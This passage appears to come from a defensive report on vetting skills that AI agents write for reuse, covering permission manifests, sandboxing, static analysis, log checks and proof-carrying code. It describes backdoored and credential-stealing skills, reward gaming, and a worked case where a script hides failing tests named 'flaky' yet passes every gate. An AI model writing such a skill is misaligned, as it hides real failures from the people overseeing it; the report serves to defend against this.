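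Reviewing only some of the work might be enough for some problems. Roesner and Kohno cite an experiment in which limited, simulated human supervision made self-evolving systems safer. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the supervisor as an AI model that comments on the system's tasks, reasoning and results. The comments go into the prompts for later steps.

The supervisor reduced the average success rate of harmful prompts for all six models tested. In the best case, the rate fell from 12.8% to 7.9%, and the model's resistance to gaming its rewards rose from 34.1% to 73.2%. Reviewing only some steps worked almost as well as reviewing every step.

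This is weak evidence for human review of stored code, because the supervisor wasn't a person and the systems retrained a model's weights instead of saving skills. Occasional feedback may correct a gradual decline in safety, because the decline shows up in many steps. But a backdoor may be in just one skill, and a curator who reads one skill in five at random has an 80% chance of missing it.

### Limiting what a skill can do

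A permission manifest lists the actions a skill may take, such as reading a certain folder or contacting a certain website. It is much quicker to read than the code. The manifest for summarise_tests, the skill that runs a project's tests and lists the failures, might allow it to read the project folder, start the test program and write one report.

The harness blocks any tool call that isn't on the list. But a script can open a network connection without making a tool call, so the sandbox has to enforce the same limits on the script and any program it starts. With those limits, the credential-stealing code in Wu and colleagues' experiment could not have contacted its server, even if every reviewer had missed it. The limits also apply to skills that contain only prose, as most do.

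If the agent writes the manifest, it can request more access than the skill needs. A reviewer may notice that a test-summary skill doesn't need network access. Harmful use of access that the skill does need is harder to notice. A skill that downloads packages needs the same network permission whether or not it checks the server's certificate, so the manifest wouldn't reveal the flaw that Roesner and Kohno's agents learned.

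Static analysis checks, without running a script, whether it could exceed the access its manifest declares. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, sorts access into four levels (none, read, write and admin) and compares the level the code could reach with the level declared. He proves that, within the behaviour his model covers, a skill that passes can't exceed its declared access.

SkillFortify missed 7% of malicious skills. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a skill can do harm within its declared access or in ways the proof's model doesn't cover. Bhardwaj also found that tracking data through a skill caught nothing that pattern matching had missed. That is a concern because attackers can often evade pattern matching by rewriting a line or two.

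Metere also proposes a check after the skill has run. It compares the changes made to a set of files with the changes that the log records as approved and completed. The run passes only if the two sets match exactly in the type and target of each action. If summarise_tests had approval to write report.txt but a settings file also changed, the first set would contain an extra change and the run would fail.

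Metere tried this in 27,000 simulated runs. In 21,600 of them he inserted one of four faults, such as a write that bypassed the gate. The check found every fault and raised no false alarms in the clean runs. But the check was designed to find these kinds of mismatch, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

In another test, ten families of AI models wrote 4,816 attempted attacks, and Metere's open-source system caught 76.3% of them without blocking any harmless requests. Metere, whose company develops the software, says the missed attempts contained no real attack. The check doesn't examine what a skill writes, so a skill could put a false result in report.txt and still pass.

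### Proofs that come with the code

In the 1990s, George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. The computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program. This makes the idea attractive for code written by agents.

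*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to show that a skill stays within its manifest. The method lists everything each script could do, and the harness rejects any tool call outside the manifest. The method then searches for any sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that could change something without a matching log entry. The results come with the skill in a signed bundle, but the harness repeats the checks before loading the skill.

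In Metere's worked example, a skill that summarises web pages had permission to contact certain addresses and read a cache folder. The analysis showed that its script also wrote to the folder, so the operator had to either add write permission or change the script.

Metere has released code with 53 unit tests, but he reports no results on a collection of real skills. His theorems assume an analysis that never misses a possible action, whereas the released code looks for text patterns and could miss an action written in an unusual way.

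The search has a similar limitation, because the released version tries every possible sequence. Each call can use one of the declared permissions or fall outside them, so ten permissions and eight calls give 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million. The worked example has three permissions and up to 100 calls, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or more than 10⁶⁰. Checking that example requires a separate solver program that can rule out many sequences at once.

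The harness repeats the analysis and the search, so people have to trust the programs that do them as well as a small proof checker. Some useful skills would also fail. Summarise_tests, for example, runs a project's own tests, and the method assumes that any program it hasn't analysed could do anything.

The evidence for these proposals varies widely:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Signed quarantine gate | A proof, with no experiment |
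| Static analysis against declared permissions | A proof and a test on 540 skills |
| Comparing the log with actual changes | Simulated runs and a test with attacks written by AI models |
| Proofs that come with the skill | Proof sketches, working code and one worked example |
| AI review of an agent's edits to its harness | A 161-day deployment, with no count of harmful changes missed |
| AI supervision during self-evolution | Experiments on six models that retrained their weights |

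### One skill from draft to reuse

Suppose an agent writes summarise_tests as a Python script, and its owner combines several of these checks:

1. The agent writes the skill and tries it in a sandbox with fake credentials and no network access. This precaution comes first because Wu and colleagues' agents ran their harmful tools before the harness stored them.
2. The harness moves the skill to quarantine, along with a record of everything the agent read while writing it.
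3. A program on another machine compares the script with its manifest and runs tests that the agent can't read or edit.
4. A person reads the script, the manifest and the test results. If they approve the skill, they sign its exact bytes with a key that the agent can't reach.
5. When a later task needs the skill, the verifier checks the signature and the log, and the sandbox allows only the actions in the manifest.
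6. If the agent edits the skill, the new version goes back into quarantine.

This process would stop a script from sending passwords to a stranger, even if the reviewer missed the line that does so, because the sandbox blocks the connection. It would also stop anyone from changing the script after approval.

Suppose the script leaves out any failing test with "flaky" in its name. Programmers use that word for tests that fail at random, so a reviewer might approve the line. But anyone who can rename a test could then hide a real failure, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password.

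This subversion could pass the whole gate. The script does only what its manifest allows, and its signature is genuine. The gate's tests would miss the problem unless one of them included a failing test with "flaky" in its name. A second model's version of the script might list the failure that this one hides, but testers would notice the difference only if they ran both versions on a project with such a failure.

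The harm could spread if the gate used summarise_tests to report on other skills. A later skill could fail a security test whose name contains "flaky", and the reviewer would never see the failure. To prevent this, the gate should use only tools that the agent didn't write.
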